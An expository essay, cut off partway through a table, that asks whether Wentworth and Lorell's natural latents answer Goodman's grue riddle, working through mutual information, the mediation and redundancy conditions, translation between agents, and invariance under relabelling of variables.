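# Do natural latents escape the grue problem? Mutual information, redescription and the choice of variables

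## Goodman's riddle and the measures needed to state the question

The American philosopher Nelson Goodman set out the new riddle of induction, a problem about how to generalise from experience, in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). He used an invented colour word, "grue", to show that the same observations can support contradictory predictions, depending on the words used to record them. David Hume had posed an older problem of induction, about what justifies anyone in expecting the future to resemble the past. As Speaks (2006) explains in *Goodman's new riddle of induction*, Goodman held that Hume's problem has no solution and needs none. The remaining problem was to say which generalisations a given set of observations supports.

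The riddle bears on any theory that claims to find the right concepts for describing a system. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) presents one such theory. It defines natural latents by the information that the parts of a system share. The definition uses no words for colours or other particular properties, so it looks like a candidate answer to Goodman.

### Grue and bleen

Let t be some time, say midnight tonight. Under Goodman's definition, a thing examined before t is grue if and only if it is green, and any other thing is grue if and only if it is blue. "Bleen" swaps the colours, so a thing examined before t is bleen if and only if it is blue, and any other thing is bleen if and only if it is green. A thing doesn't have to change colour to be grue. A green emerald that a jeweller examined last week is grue today, and so is a blue one that sits in the ground until next year.

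Suppose people have examined a thousand emeralds, all before t, and found them all green. All thousand are then also grue. A simple rule of induction holds that a generalisation gains support from its instances, so the stones support "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. Yet the two generalisations imply different colours for the first new emerald dug up tomorrow. Goodman had tried the idea nine years earlier with marbles, in a version Neth recalls in *Random Emeralds*. Marbles come out of an urn, and every one so far is "S", which means drawn by VE day and red, or drawn later and not red. A predicate is projectible if its past instances support expecting further ones. Nearly everyone takes "green" to be projectible and "grue" not to be, but it is hard to say why.

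The obvious objection is that "grue" is contrived, because its definition mentions a date and the definition of "green" does not. A table shows Goodman's reply most clearly.

| | Someone examines it before t | Nobody examines it before t |
|---|---|---|
| Green | grue | bleen |
| Blue | bleen | grue |

We can use the table to define grue and bleen in terms of green and blue, or green and blue in terms of grue and bleen. A thing is green if and only if it is grue and examined before t, or bleen and not examined before t. It is blue if and only if it is bleen and examined before t, or grue and not examined before t. For a speaker who grew up with "grue" and "bleen", the definition of "green" mentions a date and the definition of "grue" does not. Mentioning a date therefore cannot be what disqualifies a predicate, because whether its definition mentions one depends on which vocabulary the speaker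 starts with.

Using probabilities does not by itself solve the problem. A Bayesian reasoner, who holds beliefs as probabilities and revises them as evidence comes in, compares two hypotheses by how probable each makes the evidence. Neth points out that "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" both predict exactly the observations made so far. If the reasoner initially thought the two equally likely, they remain equally likely after a million green emeralds are observed before t. Any preference for green must therefore come from the prior probabilities, and without a reason behind it, that preference can look like prejudice. Neth, whose own reply relies on random sampling, wants a difference between green and grue that constrains those priors and does not depend on which words a language treats as basic.

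### Projecting a predicate and marking a category

The riddle combines two questions. The first is which predicates a reasoner should extend from the cases seen so far to the rest. The second is which predicates mark real categories and which group things arbitrarily. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* entry illustrates the second question without any reference to prediction. Grouping all samples of zinc together seems natural, while grouping Trajan's column with the number two and Julius Caesar seems arbitrary. The encyclopedia's *Natural Properties* entry opens with similar contrasts, including green versus grue, and being electrically charged versus being electrically charged and not part of a fish.

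The philosopher David Lewis wanted one notion of naturalness to settle both questions. In *The Role of Naturalness in Lewis's Theory of Meaning*, Weatherson calls properties "M-natural" if they are natural in the metaphysical sense and "E-natural" if it is rational to project them, and says it is not obvious that a single division can serve both purposes. One of Neth's cases shows how a property could be M-natural without being E-natural. A shady broker shows a customer emeralds one by one and also sells bets on the colour of the next. Green is still as good a category as before, but the customer has little reason to expect the next stone to be green rather than grue.

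W. V. Quine treated the questions about categories and prediction as connected. In his essay "Natural Kinds" he took projectible predicates to be those that are true of the members of a kind, and he explained kinds by similarity. He thought people are born with a sense of which things are alike, and that science gradually replaces it with a better one. In a passage that *Evolution Quotes* reprints, he counts two things as alike, by the improved standard, to the extent that one could replace the other in the "cosmic machine" that science uncovers. On that view, a good enough account of categories would also provide an account of prediction. If Weatherson's doubt is right, a theory could answer the question about categories without answering the one about prediction.

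### Measuring shared information with two coins

To say exactly what survives a change of vocabulary takes some probability theory, and two coins are enough to introduce it.

The sample space is the set of all complete outcomes. For two coins it has four members: HH, HT, TH and TT. A random variable is a rule that gives every outcome a value. The first coin, X, has the value heads at HH and HT and tails at TH and TT. The second coin, Y, has the value heads at HH and TH and tails at HT and TT. A third variable, M, for "match", has the value "same" at HH and TT and "different" at HT and TH. M fits the definition of a random variable just as well as X and Y do.

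A joint distribution gives the probability of every combination of values. For example, someone could toss two coins separately, toss one and lay the second down the same way up, or toss one and lay the second the same way up with probability 3/4 and the opposite way up otherwise. Each coin comes up heads half the time in all three cases, so only the joint distribution distinguishes the cases.

| Pair | HH | HT | TH | TT | H(Y given X) | I(X;Y) |
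|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Copied | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| Leaning | 3/8 | 1/8 | 1/8 | 3/8 | 0.81 bits | 0.19 bits |

Two variables are independent if the probability of every combination of their values equals the product of the separate probabilities. The separate coins are independent, since each combination has probability 1/4, which is 1/2 times 1/2. The leaning coins are not, since HH has probability 3/8 instead of 1/4.

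The last two columns need the notion of entropy, written H, which measures uncertainty. Cover and Thomas (2006), in *Elements of Information Theory*, define it as

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x),

where the sum runs over the values of X, p(x) is the probability of each value, and log₂ is the power to which 2 must rise to give a number. For 1/2 that power is −1, so a fair coin has an entropy of ½ × 1 + ½ × 1 = 1 bit, the content of one yes-or-no question. A coin that lands heads three times in four is easier to guess. Its entropy is ¾ × 0.415 + ¼ × 2, or about 0.81 bits. The same formula applied to the four outcomes of the separate pair gives 2 bits for the pair as a whole.

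Conditional entropy, H(Y|X), is the average uncertainty that remains about Y once X is known. With separate coins, knowing the first doesn't reduce the uncertainty about the second, so 1 bit remains. With the copied coin, no uncertainty remains, and Cover and Thomas note that this happens exactly when Y is a function of X. With the leaning coin, the second has a 3/4 chance of matching the first whichever way the first lands, so 0.81 bits remain.

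Mutual information is the average reduction in uncertainty about Y from knowing X, I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X). It is 0 for the separate coins, 1 for the copy, and 1 − 0.81 = 0.19 for the leaning pair. It is symmetric, so Y gives as much information about X as X gives about Y, and it is zero exactly when the variables are independent.

Conditional mutual information, I(X;Y|Z), is the average mutual information between X and Y once a third variable Z is known. It can be larger than the mutual information without Z. Cover and Thomas take two independent fair coin tosses and let Z be the number of heads. If Z is 0 or 2, both results are already known, so they share no further information. If Z is 1, which happens half the time, the first toss is still equally likely to be heads or tails, but the second determines it, so they share 1 bit. On average the tosses share ½ bit given Z, although they share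 none without it. Conditioning can also remove shared information. Suppose a fair coin toss decides whether two other coins are both double-headed or both double-tailed. Tosses of those two coins share 1 bit, but they share none once it is known which kind they are.

### Factorization, relabelling and mixing

All these quantities can be defined only after someone has described the pair as X and Y. A factorization describes the state of a whole system as a list of separate variables. Garrabrant (2021) defines this precisely in *Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets*. Each variable sorts the outcomes into groups, and the list is a factorization if choosing one group from every variable always leaves exactly one outcome. A set of four outcomes has four factorizations. One is trivial, a single variable with four values. For the coins, the others are X with Y, X with M, and Y with M. X,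 Y and M together are not a factorization, because no outcome is "heads, heads, different". Garrabrant counts 1,681 factorizations for the eight outcomes of three coins, and about 182 billion for sixteen outcomes.

A relabelling keeps the factorization and renames values one-to-one within each variable separately. For example, we could swap the names "heads" and "tails" for the second coin. The probabilities in the leaning pair's row then change places, and a pair that mostly agreed now mostly disagrees, but the mutual information between X and Y is still 0.19 bits.

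A mixing redefinition is also one-to-one on the whole state, but at least one of its new variables depends on several old ones. For example, replacing X and Y with X and M is a mixing redefinition because M depends on both coins. No information about the state is lost, and the leaning pair has an entropy of 1.81 bits under either description. But the mutual information between the two variables falls from 0.19 bits to zero, because X and M are independent. The combination "first coin heads, coins the same" has probability 3/8, which is exactly 1/2 times 3/4, and the other combinations work out likewise. A person who started with X and M could fairly say that Y is the contrived variable, since it is heads when X is heads and the coins match or when X is tails and they differ. This definition has the same form as that of "green" in terms of grue, bleen and the date.

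Redescribing colours as grue and bleen can be either a relabelling or a mixing redefinition, depending on the variables. If the variables are the colours of two emeralds, one examined today and one that nobody will examine until next year, the redescription renames green as "grue" for the first stone and "bleen" for the second, which is a relabelling. If the variables are instead the colour of a single emerald of unknown history and whether anyone examines it before t, replacing colour with grue-or-bleen creates a variable that depends on both of the old ones. This is a mixing redefinition.

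### The appeal of a criterion without names

Goodman's argument works by changing names, which does not affect the measures of information theory. Cover and Thomas observe that entropy depends only on a variable's probabilities, not on the values it takes. *A Visual Guide to Natural Latents* shows with pictures that shuffling the labels along the axes of a joint distribution can break up its blocks, yet the result is information-theoretically identical to the original and satisfies the same conditions. A criterion for good concepts stated in these terms would seem to have the independence from language that Neth asks for. Before natural latents, Yudkowsky (2008), in *Mutual Information, and Density in Thingspace*, proposed that carving reality at its joints means drawing boundaries around unusually high concentrations of probability. On this account, a word such as "wiggin", for people with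 green eyes and black hair, is useful only if the two features occur together more often than they would by chance, or if they help to predict some further feature. A reader asked how to measure distance in such a space, which is a fair worry about "concentrations". Mutual information doesn't require distances, but it does require a joint distribution over variables that someone has already chosen.

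A natural latent is a variable that leaves the parts of a system independent once it is known, and that anyone could work out from each part alone. Wentworth and Lorell openly state that their theorems assume the agents involved can agree on some way to break the system into parts. Garrabrant similarly observes that Judea Pearl's method of inferring causes from statistics relies on a prior decision about how the world divides into variables, as well as on data. In the comments under the post *Natural Latents: The Concepts*, one participant calls the choice of axes "still a separate degree of freedom" that has to be handled somehow. The question is whether the two conditions on natural latents remove the symmetry between green and grue, or move it from the choice of predicates to the choice of variables.

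## The two conditions that define a natural latent

Wentworth and Lorell define a natural latent relative to particular observables, X1, X2 and so on, and their joint probability distribution. In a simple example, a dealer has two packs of cards. One pack is half hearts and half diamonds, and the other is half spades and half clubs. The dealer tosses a fair coin to choose a pack. A player draws a card from it, notes the suit and puts the card back, and then a second player does the same with the same pack. X1 is the first player's suit and X2 is the second player's.

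| First player's suit | Second: hearts | Second: diamonds | Second: spades | Second: clubs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts | 1/8 | 1/8 | 0 | 0 |
| Diamonds | 1/8 | 1/8 | 0 | 0 |
| Spades | 0 | 0 | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| Clubs | 0 | 0 | 1/8 | 1/8 |

The two suits are not independent, because a player who draws a heart knows that the other card is also red. The colour of the pack explains this dependence. It is a latent variable, meaning a variable that is not among the observables but that a model can use to explain how they are related. Latent variables are usually written Λ, the Greek capital lambda.

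### Mediation and redundancy

A latent satisfies mediation if the observables are independent of each other given the latent. For two observables this means

I(X1;X2|Λ) = 0.

The colour of the pack meets this condition. Given that the pack is red, the second player has an even chance of drawing a heart or a diamond, whatever the first player drew. A variable that satisfies mediation is called a mediator. Wentworth and Lorell's standard example is the bias of a die. Earlier rolls help predict later ones only by giving information about the bias, so the rolls are independent given the bias.

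A latent satisfies redundancy if anyone could work it out from each observable alone, so that

H(Λ|Xi) = 0 for each i.

The colour of the pack meets this condition too, since either player can infer it from one card. Wentworth and Lorell's own example is a picture of a bicycle, with small patches of the picture as the observables. The bicycle's colour is redundant to the extent that any one patch reveals it.

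Either condition is easy to satisfy alone. A constant is redundant over any observables because its value is known without looking at them. X1 is a mediator between X1 and X2 because, once X1 is known, there is no uncertainty about it left for X2 to reduce. A natural latent has to satisfy both conditions. Wentworth and Lorell's physical example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium. Well-separated chunks of the gas all have the same temperature and, given that temperature, their detailed states are independent.

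Few real cases meet the two conditions exactly, so both have approximate versions. For two observables, the mediation error is I(X1;X2|Λ), the number of bits they still share given the latent. For more than two, it is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the true distribution is from one that makes the observables independent given Λ. The redundancy error for each observable is H(Λ|Xi), the uncertainty about the latent that remains given that observable. A latent is natural to within ε if none of these errors exceeds ε. The definition sets no threshold for ε, so approximate naturalness is a matter of degree.

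### Why any mediator determines any redundant variable

Wentworth and Lorell's main theorem concerns two latents that may come from quite different models. If Λ is a mediator and Λ′ is a redundant variable over the same observables, then Λ determines Λ′. This is because Λ′ can be recovered from either observable alone, so it is part of the information they share, and Λ accounts for all of that information.

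They prove the theorem with diagrams, but for two observables a short calculation is enough. By redundancy, Λ′ is a function of each observable, so Λ′ = f1(X1) = f2(X2). Applying a function to a variable cannot create information about another variable. Therefore

I(f1(X1);f2(X2)|Λ) ≤ I(X1;X2|Λ).

Both functions on the left are equal to Λ′, and the information a variable shares with itself is its whole entropy. The left side is therefore H(Λ′|Λ), which gives

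H(Λ′|Λ) ≤ I(X1;X2|Λ).

If Λ mediates exactly, the right side is zero, and no uncertainty about Λ′ remains once someone knows Λ.

The approximate case takes two more steps. Write ε_med for the mediation error of Λ, and ε1 and ε2 for the redundancy errors of Λ′, which are H(Λ′|X1) and H(Λ′|X2). The uncertainty about Λ′ given Λ consists of a part that X1 would remove and a part that it would leave:

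H(Λ′|Λ) = I(Λ′;X1|Λ) + H(Λ′|Λ,X1).

The last term is at most ε1, because knowing Λ as well as X1 cannot increase the average uncertainty. The other term can only grow if we put X2 alongside Λ′:

I(Λ′;X1|Λ) ≤ I(X2;X1|Λ) + I(Λ′;X1|Λ,X2) ≤ ε_med + ε2.

Adding the parts gives H(Λ′|Λ) ≤ ε_med + ε1 + ε2. If both redundancy errors are at most ε_red, the sum is at most ε_med + 2ε_red, which is Wentworth and Lorell's bound.

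In their example, Carol is about to flip a coin and considers every bias from 0 to 1 equally likely. She flips it 1,000 times and takes the median, which amounts to recording whether heads or tails came up more often. She then does the same with another 1,000 flips. The two batches are the observables. The coin's bias is an exact mediator because the flips are independent given the bias. The median of the first batch is nearly redundant because Carol can calculate it from the first batch and can usually guess it from the second.

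The uncertainty about the first median given the second batch is 0.058 bits, which agrees with a rough estimate. A thousand flips determine the bias to within about 0.03, so the median is seriously uncertain only if the bias lies in a band about 0.06 wide around one half. Within that band, the uncertainty is roughly 1 bit. With ε_med = 0 and ε_red = 0.058, the theorem implies that the uncertainty about the median given the bias is at most about 0.12 bits. This bound falls to 0.058 bits if we keep the two redundancy errors separate, because the error for the first batch is zero. The actual uncertainty is about 0.04 bits.

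Carol's median illustrates the theorem but is not a natural latent. The two batches share nearly 4 bits of information, mostly about how far the bias is from one half, and the median carries only 1 bit. Given the median, the batches still share nearly 3 bits.

### Smallest mediator, largest redundant variable

Suppose a variable Λ satisfies both conditions. Because Λ is redundant, every other mediator determines it, so Λ is the smallest mediator. In the card game, the first player's suit is a mediator with an entropy of 2 bits, and it determines the colour of the pack, which has an entropy of 1 bit. Because Λ is also a mediator, it determines every other redundant variable, so it is the largest redundant variable.

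It follows that any two natural latents Λ and Λ′ over the same observables determine each other, so a natural latent is unique up to a one-to-one renaming of its values. One modeller may call the packs "red" and "black" and another may call them "0" and "1", but both must sort the deals the same way. In the approximate case, each latent has an entropy of at most ε_med + 2ε_red given the other.

*Daniel C's Shortform* describes the same facts as a range of entropies, from that of the largest redundant variable up to that of the smallest mediator. A latent below the range can take in more shared information without losing redundancy, and one above it can drop information without losing mediation. Within the range, reducing the error in one condition increases the error in the other. A natural latent exists when the two ends of the range are equal, and an approximate one exists when they are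 close.

### Translation between Alice and Bob

The purpose of the theorem is to show when two people, or two agents of any kind, can translate their concepts into each other's terms. Alice and Bob each have a model of the same environment, with latents of their own choosing. Alice would like a guarantee that her latent is a function of Bob's, whatever latent Bob turns out to use. The translation theorem has four premises:

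1. Alice and Bob describe the environment with the same two observables, X1 and X2.
2. They have the same predictive distribution, meaning that they assign the same probability to every combination of values of X1 and X2.
3. In Alice's model, her latent mediates between X1 and X2.
4. In Bob's model, his latent mediates between X1 and X2.

Given these premises, Alice has her guarantee if and only if her latent is natural.

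A natural latent is sufficient because Alice can compute hers as either f1(X1) or f2(X2), and she is certain that the two results will agree. Bob assigns the same probabilities to the observables, so he is also certain that they will agree. The two functions therefore define a redundant variable in Bob's model, and his latent determines that variable because it is a mediator. Bob's latent need not be natural, and it can contain any amount of further detail. He may also disagree with Alice about other observables.

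The converse holds because X1 and X2 are themselves mediators, so Bob could use either as his latent. If Alice's latent is a function of Bob's whichever he picks, it must be a function of X1 and also of X2, which is the redundancy condition. Her latent also mediates, by the third premise, so it is natural. Without that premise, she could use a constant, which is a function of any latent.

With small errors in mediation and redundancy, the conclusion still holds approximately: Alice's latent has low entropy given Bob's, instead of being an exact function of it. The theorem does not allow for small errors in the second premise, which rules out a case where one person expects tomorrow's emerald to be green and another expects it to be blue. The first premise is the assumption mentioned earlier, that the agents can agree on "*some* way to break up X". Wentworth and Lorell usually picture X1 and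 X2 as separated in space or time, but the proof does not require this, so the theorem gives no reason to prefer one choice of observables to another.

### When an exact natural latent exists

Many distributions have no natural latent. If Λ is natural, redundancy implies the deterministic constraint that f1(X1) = f2(X2) with probability 1, so a fact about X1 always matches a fact about X2. Mediation implies that the observables are independent given the value of this constraint. Conversely, if two observables are independent given the value of such a constraint, that value is a natural latent. In the card game, the constraint is that both cards have the same colour. The table shows that the possible combinations form separate blocks and that the suits are independent within each block.

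An exact natural latent also contains exactly as many bits as its observables share. Because Λ is a function of X1, listing it beside X1 adds nothing:

I(X1;X2) = I(X1,Λ;X2) = I(Λ;X2) + I(X1;X2|Λ).

Mediation makes the last term zero. Redundancy makes I(Λ;X2) equal to H(Λ), because X2 leaves no uncertainty about Λ. Therefore

H(Λ) = I(X1;X2).

In the card example, the second player's suit has 2 bits of entropy, and 1 bit remains given the first player's suit, so the suits share 1 bit. This equals the entropy of the pack's colour. When the observables are completely independent, the natural latent is a constant with 0 bits of entropy.

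Information theorists reached the same structure decades earlier from two directions. In 1973, Péter Gács and János Körner asked how much two people could agree on without communicating if one sees only X1 and the other only X2. *Privacy-Utility Tradeoffs under Constrained Data Release Mechanisms* (2017) describes the answer using a graph. Each value of X1 and each value of X2 is a dot, and a line joins two dots if the values can occur together. Any result on which the two people are certain to agree must be the same at both ends of each line, and so throughout each connected piece. The most they can agree on is therefore which piece their values are in. The entropy of this variable is the Gács–Körner common information. *Distributions Attaining Secret Key at a Rate of the Conditional Mutual Information* (2015) notes that the variable is unique up to relabelling and that every other variable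 both people can compute is a function of it, which makes it the largest redundant variable.

Aaron Wyner in 1975 asked how simple a mediator can be. His common information is the smallest value of I(X1,X2;W) that any mediator W can have, or the least information about the observables that fully explains their dependence. *Common Information, Noise Stability, and Their Extensions* (2022) gives the relation between these quantities:

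Gács–Körner common information ≤ I(X1;X2) ≤ Wyner common information.

Both inequalities become equalities exactly when the Gács–Körner variable is also a mediator. As *Two classical answers to what do two variables share* points out, an exact natural latent exists only when all three quantities are equal. *Some new insights into information decomposition in complex systems* (2015) had already named the exact concept, calling a variable that meets both conditions a common core that "perfectly resolves" the pair. Wentworth and Lorell add the translation theorem and the tolerance for error.

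Usually the three quantities differ, as the leaning coins from the previous section illustrate.

| Observables | Gács–Körner | Mutual information | Wyner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two suits from one pack | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Fair coin and a copy that is wrong 10% of the time | 0 bits | 0.53 bits | 0.87 bits |
| Leaning coins | 0 bits | 0.19 bits | 0.61 bits |

For the 10% copy, the simplest mediator is a hidden fair coin. Each observable is a separate copy of the coin that is wrong about 5% of the time.

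The Gács–Körner column is so often zero because it depends only on which combinations are possible. *Two classical answers* takes a perfectly copied coin and, one time in a hundred, replaces the copy with a fresh toss. Every combination is now possible, so the graph is connected and the Gács–Körner figure falls from 1 bit to 0, while the mutual information falls only to 0.955 bits. Gács and Körner's original paper, whose theorem *A short proof of the Gács–Körner theorem* (2023) revisits, was titled "Common information is far less than mutual information". A theory of exact natural latents would therefore apply to almost nothing outside card games, so the usefulness of natural latents depends on how well the approximate conditions work.

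### Deterministic and stochastic natural latents

So far redundancy has meant that each observable fixes the value of the latent. A latent that satisfies mediation and this form of redundancy is a deterministic natural latent. Wentworth and Lorell have also used a weaker form, which requires only that someone who knows one observable would learn nothing more about the latent from the other:

I(Λ;X2|X1) = 0 and I(Λ;X1|X2) = 0.

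A latent that meets this condition and mediation is a stochastic natural latent. Suppose the dealer secretly tosses one more coin, and let Λ be the colour of the pack together with the result of that toss. Neither player can work out Λ from their own card, so it is not a deterministic natural latent. But once a player has seen their own card, the other player's card adds no information about Λ, so it is a stochastic natural latent. Every deterministic natural latent is also a stochastic one, since I(Λ;X2|X1) cannot exceed H(Λ|X1).

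Latents of the weaker, stochastic form are not unique. A different secret toss gives the dealer a different stochastic natural latent, and neither latent determines the other. *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* introduced the stricter, deterministic form in 2024 and showed that its latents are approximately unique. Wentworth and Lorell still used the stochastic form in a March 2025 version of their paper, with a correspondingly weaker guarantee for Alice, and switched to the deterministic form that September. Stochastic latents are easier to find in data, however, because one can look for three variables each of which mediates between the other two.

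The stochastic errors also obey a simple identity, which *Approximate natural latents have exact prices* derives for any latent and any two observables:

I(Λ;X2|X1) + I(Λ;X1|X2) = I(X1,X2;Λ) − I(X1;X2) + I(X1;X2|Λ).

The left side is the total redundancy error, and the last term is the mediation error. If mediation is exact, the least possible total redundancy error is therefore the gap between Wyner's common information and the mutual information. For the 10% copy in the table, this gap is 0.34 bits, or 0.17 bits for each observable. A related lemma appears in *An Elementary Completeness Proof for Secure Two-Party Computation Primitives* (2014), a cryptography paper.

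Making the observables agree more closely does not always reduce the errors. For two measurements with a joint bell-curve (Gaussian) distribution, the redundancy error of the best exact mediator rises towards half a bit per observable as their correlation approaches 1. It drops to zero only when the measurements are identical. Allowing some mediation error lowers the redundancy error, but when the correlation is nearly perfect, at least one of the two errors is still about a fifth of a bit or more for every latent.

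A similar limit applies to one of Wentworth and Lorell's own examples, the bias of a die as an approximate natural latent over two batches of 500 rolls. Seeing the second batch after the first doubles the data and so halves the variance in the estimate of the bias, which adds half a bit of information however long the batches are. Longer batches share more information, so the half bit becomes a smaller fraction of the total. A rounded version of the bias can have a much smaller redundancy error, as Carol's median does, but it leaves more of the dependence between the batches unexplained. The error bounds also depend on the choice of observables. Because a single roll gives little information about the bias, Wentworth and Lorell get better bounds by treating the rolls as two batches than as 1,000 separate observables.

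### The withdrawn proof and its replacement

If an exact stochastic natural latent exists, then a deterministic one does too. The distribution must have the block structure of the card table, and the name of the block is a deterministic natural latent. The approximate version is much harder to prove, and Wentworth and Lorell offered a prize for a proof in April 2025. One reader of *$500 bounty problem* suggested why it might be true, using a coin whose bias is written in binary. The flips determine the first digit and leave the later ones largely random, so a latent that keeps only the first digit should do almost as well as the full bias.

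In August 2025 Wentworth and Lorell published a proof, *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*. Alfred Harwood and Jeremy Gillen tried to improve its bound and, after about 20 hours, found a fatal flaw in one step. *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent* describes their counterexamples, which Lorell helped to strengthen and which showed that the error from this step could be arbitrarily large. Wentworth and Lorell withdrew the proof. Neither the theorem about mediators and redundant variables nor the translation theorem relies on it.

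Harwood and Gillen still thought the claim was true. In their numerical searches, the best deterministic latent never had more than about 1.82 times the total error of the best stochastic one. They also noted that three deterministic latents are always available: a constant, with total error I(X1;X2), a copy of X1, with total error H(X1|X2), and a copy of X2, with total error H(X2|X1). These can all be poor choices. For example, a commenter described two strings of 2k random bits that agree on the first k and are independent on the rest. The shared half is an exact natural latent, but each of the three has a total error of k bits.

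Lorell published a valid proof of the claim in August 2026, in *Redux stochastic natural latent implies deterministic*, after a month of work with language models and Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check. The proof shows that for any two observables with finitely many values, some deterministic latent has a total error of at most C times that of any stochastic latent, where C is the same for every distribution. The first proof gave C = 1771, far above the 9 of the withdrawn version, but readers and Lorell soon reduced it to 698 and then to 96. Another result showed that C must be at least 1.948, somewhat higher than the numerical searches had suggested. One reader also proved a version for any number of observables, with a bound that depends on that number.

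The theorem limits only the sum of the errors. If we also required the deterministic latent to mediate at least as well as the stochastic one, no constant factor would suffice, as a counterexample by the AI model Claude Opus 5 shows. The counterexample uses a fair coin, a noisy copy of it, and a latent that equals the coin's result with some small probability λ and is otherwise blank. This latent's redundancy errors add up to λ times the entropy of the noise. Any deterministic latent that mediates as well has a redundancy error of at least the full entropy of the noise, which is 1/λ times as large.

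A factor of 96 is also too large to be much use in practice. For a fair coin and a noisy copy of it, at least one of a constant latent and a copy of one observable always has a total error of half a bit or less. The theorem therefore improves on those two only if some stochastic latent has a total error below about 0.005 bits.

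## Renaming values within each variable

Renaming the values of an observable does not change their probabilities, so it cannot affect whether a latent is natural. This holds even for redescriptions far stranger than grue, but it also means that the naturality criterion gives no reason to prefer green to grue.

### Why both conditions survive

Suppose X1 and X2 are observables with finitely many values, and Λ is any latent. Choose a one-to-one renaming for each observable, g1 and g2, and write X1′ = g1(X1) and X2′ = g2(X2). No two values of X1 receive the same new name, so X1′ has the value g1(x1) in exactly those outcomes where X1 has the value x1. The same is true of X2. Therefore

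P(X1′ = g1(x1), X2′ = g2(x2), Λ = λ) = P(X1 = x1, X2 = x2, Λ = λ).

The new table of joint probabilities contains the same numbers as the old one, in different places. Entropy is a sum over the table's entries and doesn't depend on their order, so H(X1′,X2′,Λ) = H(X1,X2,Λ). The same holds for any subset of the variables, such as X1 alone or X2 with Λ.

Both errors in the definition of a natural latent are combinations of these entropies:

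I(X1;X2|Λ) = H(X1,Λ) + H(X2,Λ) − H(Λ) − H(X1,X2,Λ)

H(Λ|Xi) = H(Λ,Xi) − H(Xi).

No term on the right changes, so neither error changes, and a latent that was natural to within ε remains natural to within the same ε. Renaming also cannot create a natural latent where none existed, because undoing the renaming would then destroy one. The weaker, stochastic form of redundancy holds after renaming for the same reason, as does mediation among more than two observables.

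In the card game, suppose we swap the names "hearts" and "spades" for the second player only. If the first player holds a heart, the second now reports a spade or a diamond, and the blocks in the table break up. The colour of the pack is still the natural latent. Only the rule for inferring it from the second player's report has changed, since "spades" now indicates a red pack.

We can also rename the values of the latent itself. Wentworth and Lorell give the example of a gas whose temperature, pressure and density can all vary. Together these three quantities are a natural latent over well-separated chunks of the gas. By the ideal gas law, any two of them determine the third, so the pair of temperature and pressure is the same latent as the pair of temperature and density.

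The proof needs a little more care for continuous variables. *A partial information decomposition for discrete and continuous variables* (2021) points out that differential entropy, the continuous counterpart of entropy, changes under one-to-one transformations. For example, measuring a length in centimetres instead of metres adds log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits. Mutual information stays the same under smooth one-to-one transformations of each variable. *Estimating Mutual Information* shows that these transformations multiply the joint density and the separate densities by matching factors, which cancel. Mediation is therefore safe for continuous variables too. The error H(Λ|Xi) is safe if Λ has finitely many values, but if Λ is continuous, the error depends on the units in which we measure Λ.

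The renaming must be one-to-one. If we merge some values of an observable, mediation still holds, because merging values cannot create shared information, but redundancy can fail. For example, if each player records only whether the suit is major (hearts or spades) or minor (diamonds or clubs), the two records are independent, and neither gives any information about the colour of the pack.

### Redescribing the inside of a part

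An observable can be a long list of smaller facts. Suppose the observables are two batches of 500 flips of a biased coin. Each batch has 2^500 possible sequences, and the proof allows us to rename them in any one-to-one way, such as by encrypting each batch with a fixed key. A reader would learn nothing obvious about the coin by counting the heads in an encrypted batch, but the bias would satisfy the two conditions exactly as well as before.

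*Estimating Mutual Information* gives a formula that separates the dependence inside a part from the dependence between parts. For three variables, define the total dependence as the sum of their separate entropies minus their joint entropy. Then

I(X,Y,Z) = I((X,Y);Z) + I(X;Y).

If we replace X and Y with another pair that carries the same information, only the last term can change. The leaning coins X and Y share 0.19 bits. If we lay a third coin, Z, the same way up as Y, the pair (X,Y) shares 1 bit with Z, so the total is 1.19 bits. We can also describe the pair as X and M, where M says whether X and Y match. This pair still shares 1 bit with Z, but X and M are independent, so the total falls to 1 bit.

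Whether this redescription matters depends on how the coins are grouped into observables. If the observables are the pair (X, Y) and the third coin Z, replacing Y with M is a relabelling, and the latent is still the side that Y and Z both show. If X, Y and Z are three separate observables, replacing Y with M is a mixing redefinition.

Larger observables make more redescriptions harmless. Four coins have 16 joint outcomes and about 21 trillion one-to-one redescriptions of them. If each coin is a separate observable, only 16 of these redescriptions rename values within each observable separately. If the observables are two pairs of coins, 576 do. The rest either merely exchange whole observables or combine information from different ones, and only those that combine information could still cause trouble. Wentworth made a similar point in reply to critics of the theory, saying that we can represent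 each part of a system however we like without changing anything informationally.

### Emeralds with known dates

Suppose a jeweller has ten emeralds in numbered boxes and opens one box a day, with t falling between the fifth and sixth days. All ten stones come from the same mine, which is equally likely to be one that produces only green emeralds or one that produces only blue ones. The observables are the colours of the ten stones.

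Each box has a known date, so translating into grue and bleen is a relabelling, in which "green" becomes "grue" for the first five boxes and "bleen" for the last five. The mine is a natural latent before and after the translation, because the colours are independent given the mine and anyone can work out the mine from a single box.

A person who uses the words green and blue would describe the two possibilities as "all green" and "all blue", while a person who uses grue and bleen would describe them as "five grue, then five bleen" and "five bleen, then five grue". The second pair of descriptions is longer, but both people sort the possible contents of the boxes the same way and make the same predictions. After five green stones, both expect a sixth stone of the same colour, which one calls green and the other calls bleen.

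The probabilities need not be equal. In an example from Neth, a person assigns probability 0.4 to two emeralds both being green and 0.6 to both being blue. In the other vocabulary, the first is grue and the second bleen with probability 0.4, and the reverse with probability 0.6. The mutual information between the two stones is 0.97 bits under either description.

This is an advantage over the simple rule of induction, under which the choice of words could change the conclusion. Two people who have the same predictive distribution over the boxes cannot arrive at different natural latents because they use different colour words.

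### Records of colour and date

Now suppose nobody knows in advance when a particular stone will be examined. The observable for each emerald is then a record of its colour and date, where the date is "early" if the stone is examined before t and "late" otherwise. Replacing colour with grueness (whether the stone is grue or bleen) renames each of the four possible records.

| Colour and date | Grueness and date |
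|---|---|
| Green, early | Grue, early |
| Blue, early | Bleen, early |
| Green, late | Bleen, late |
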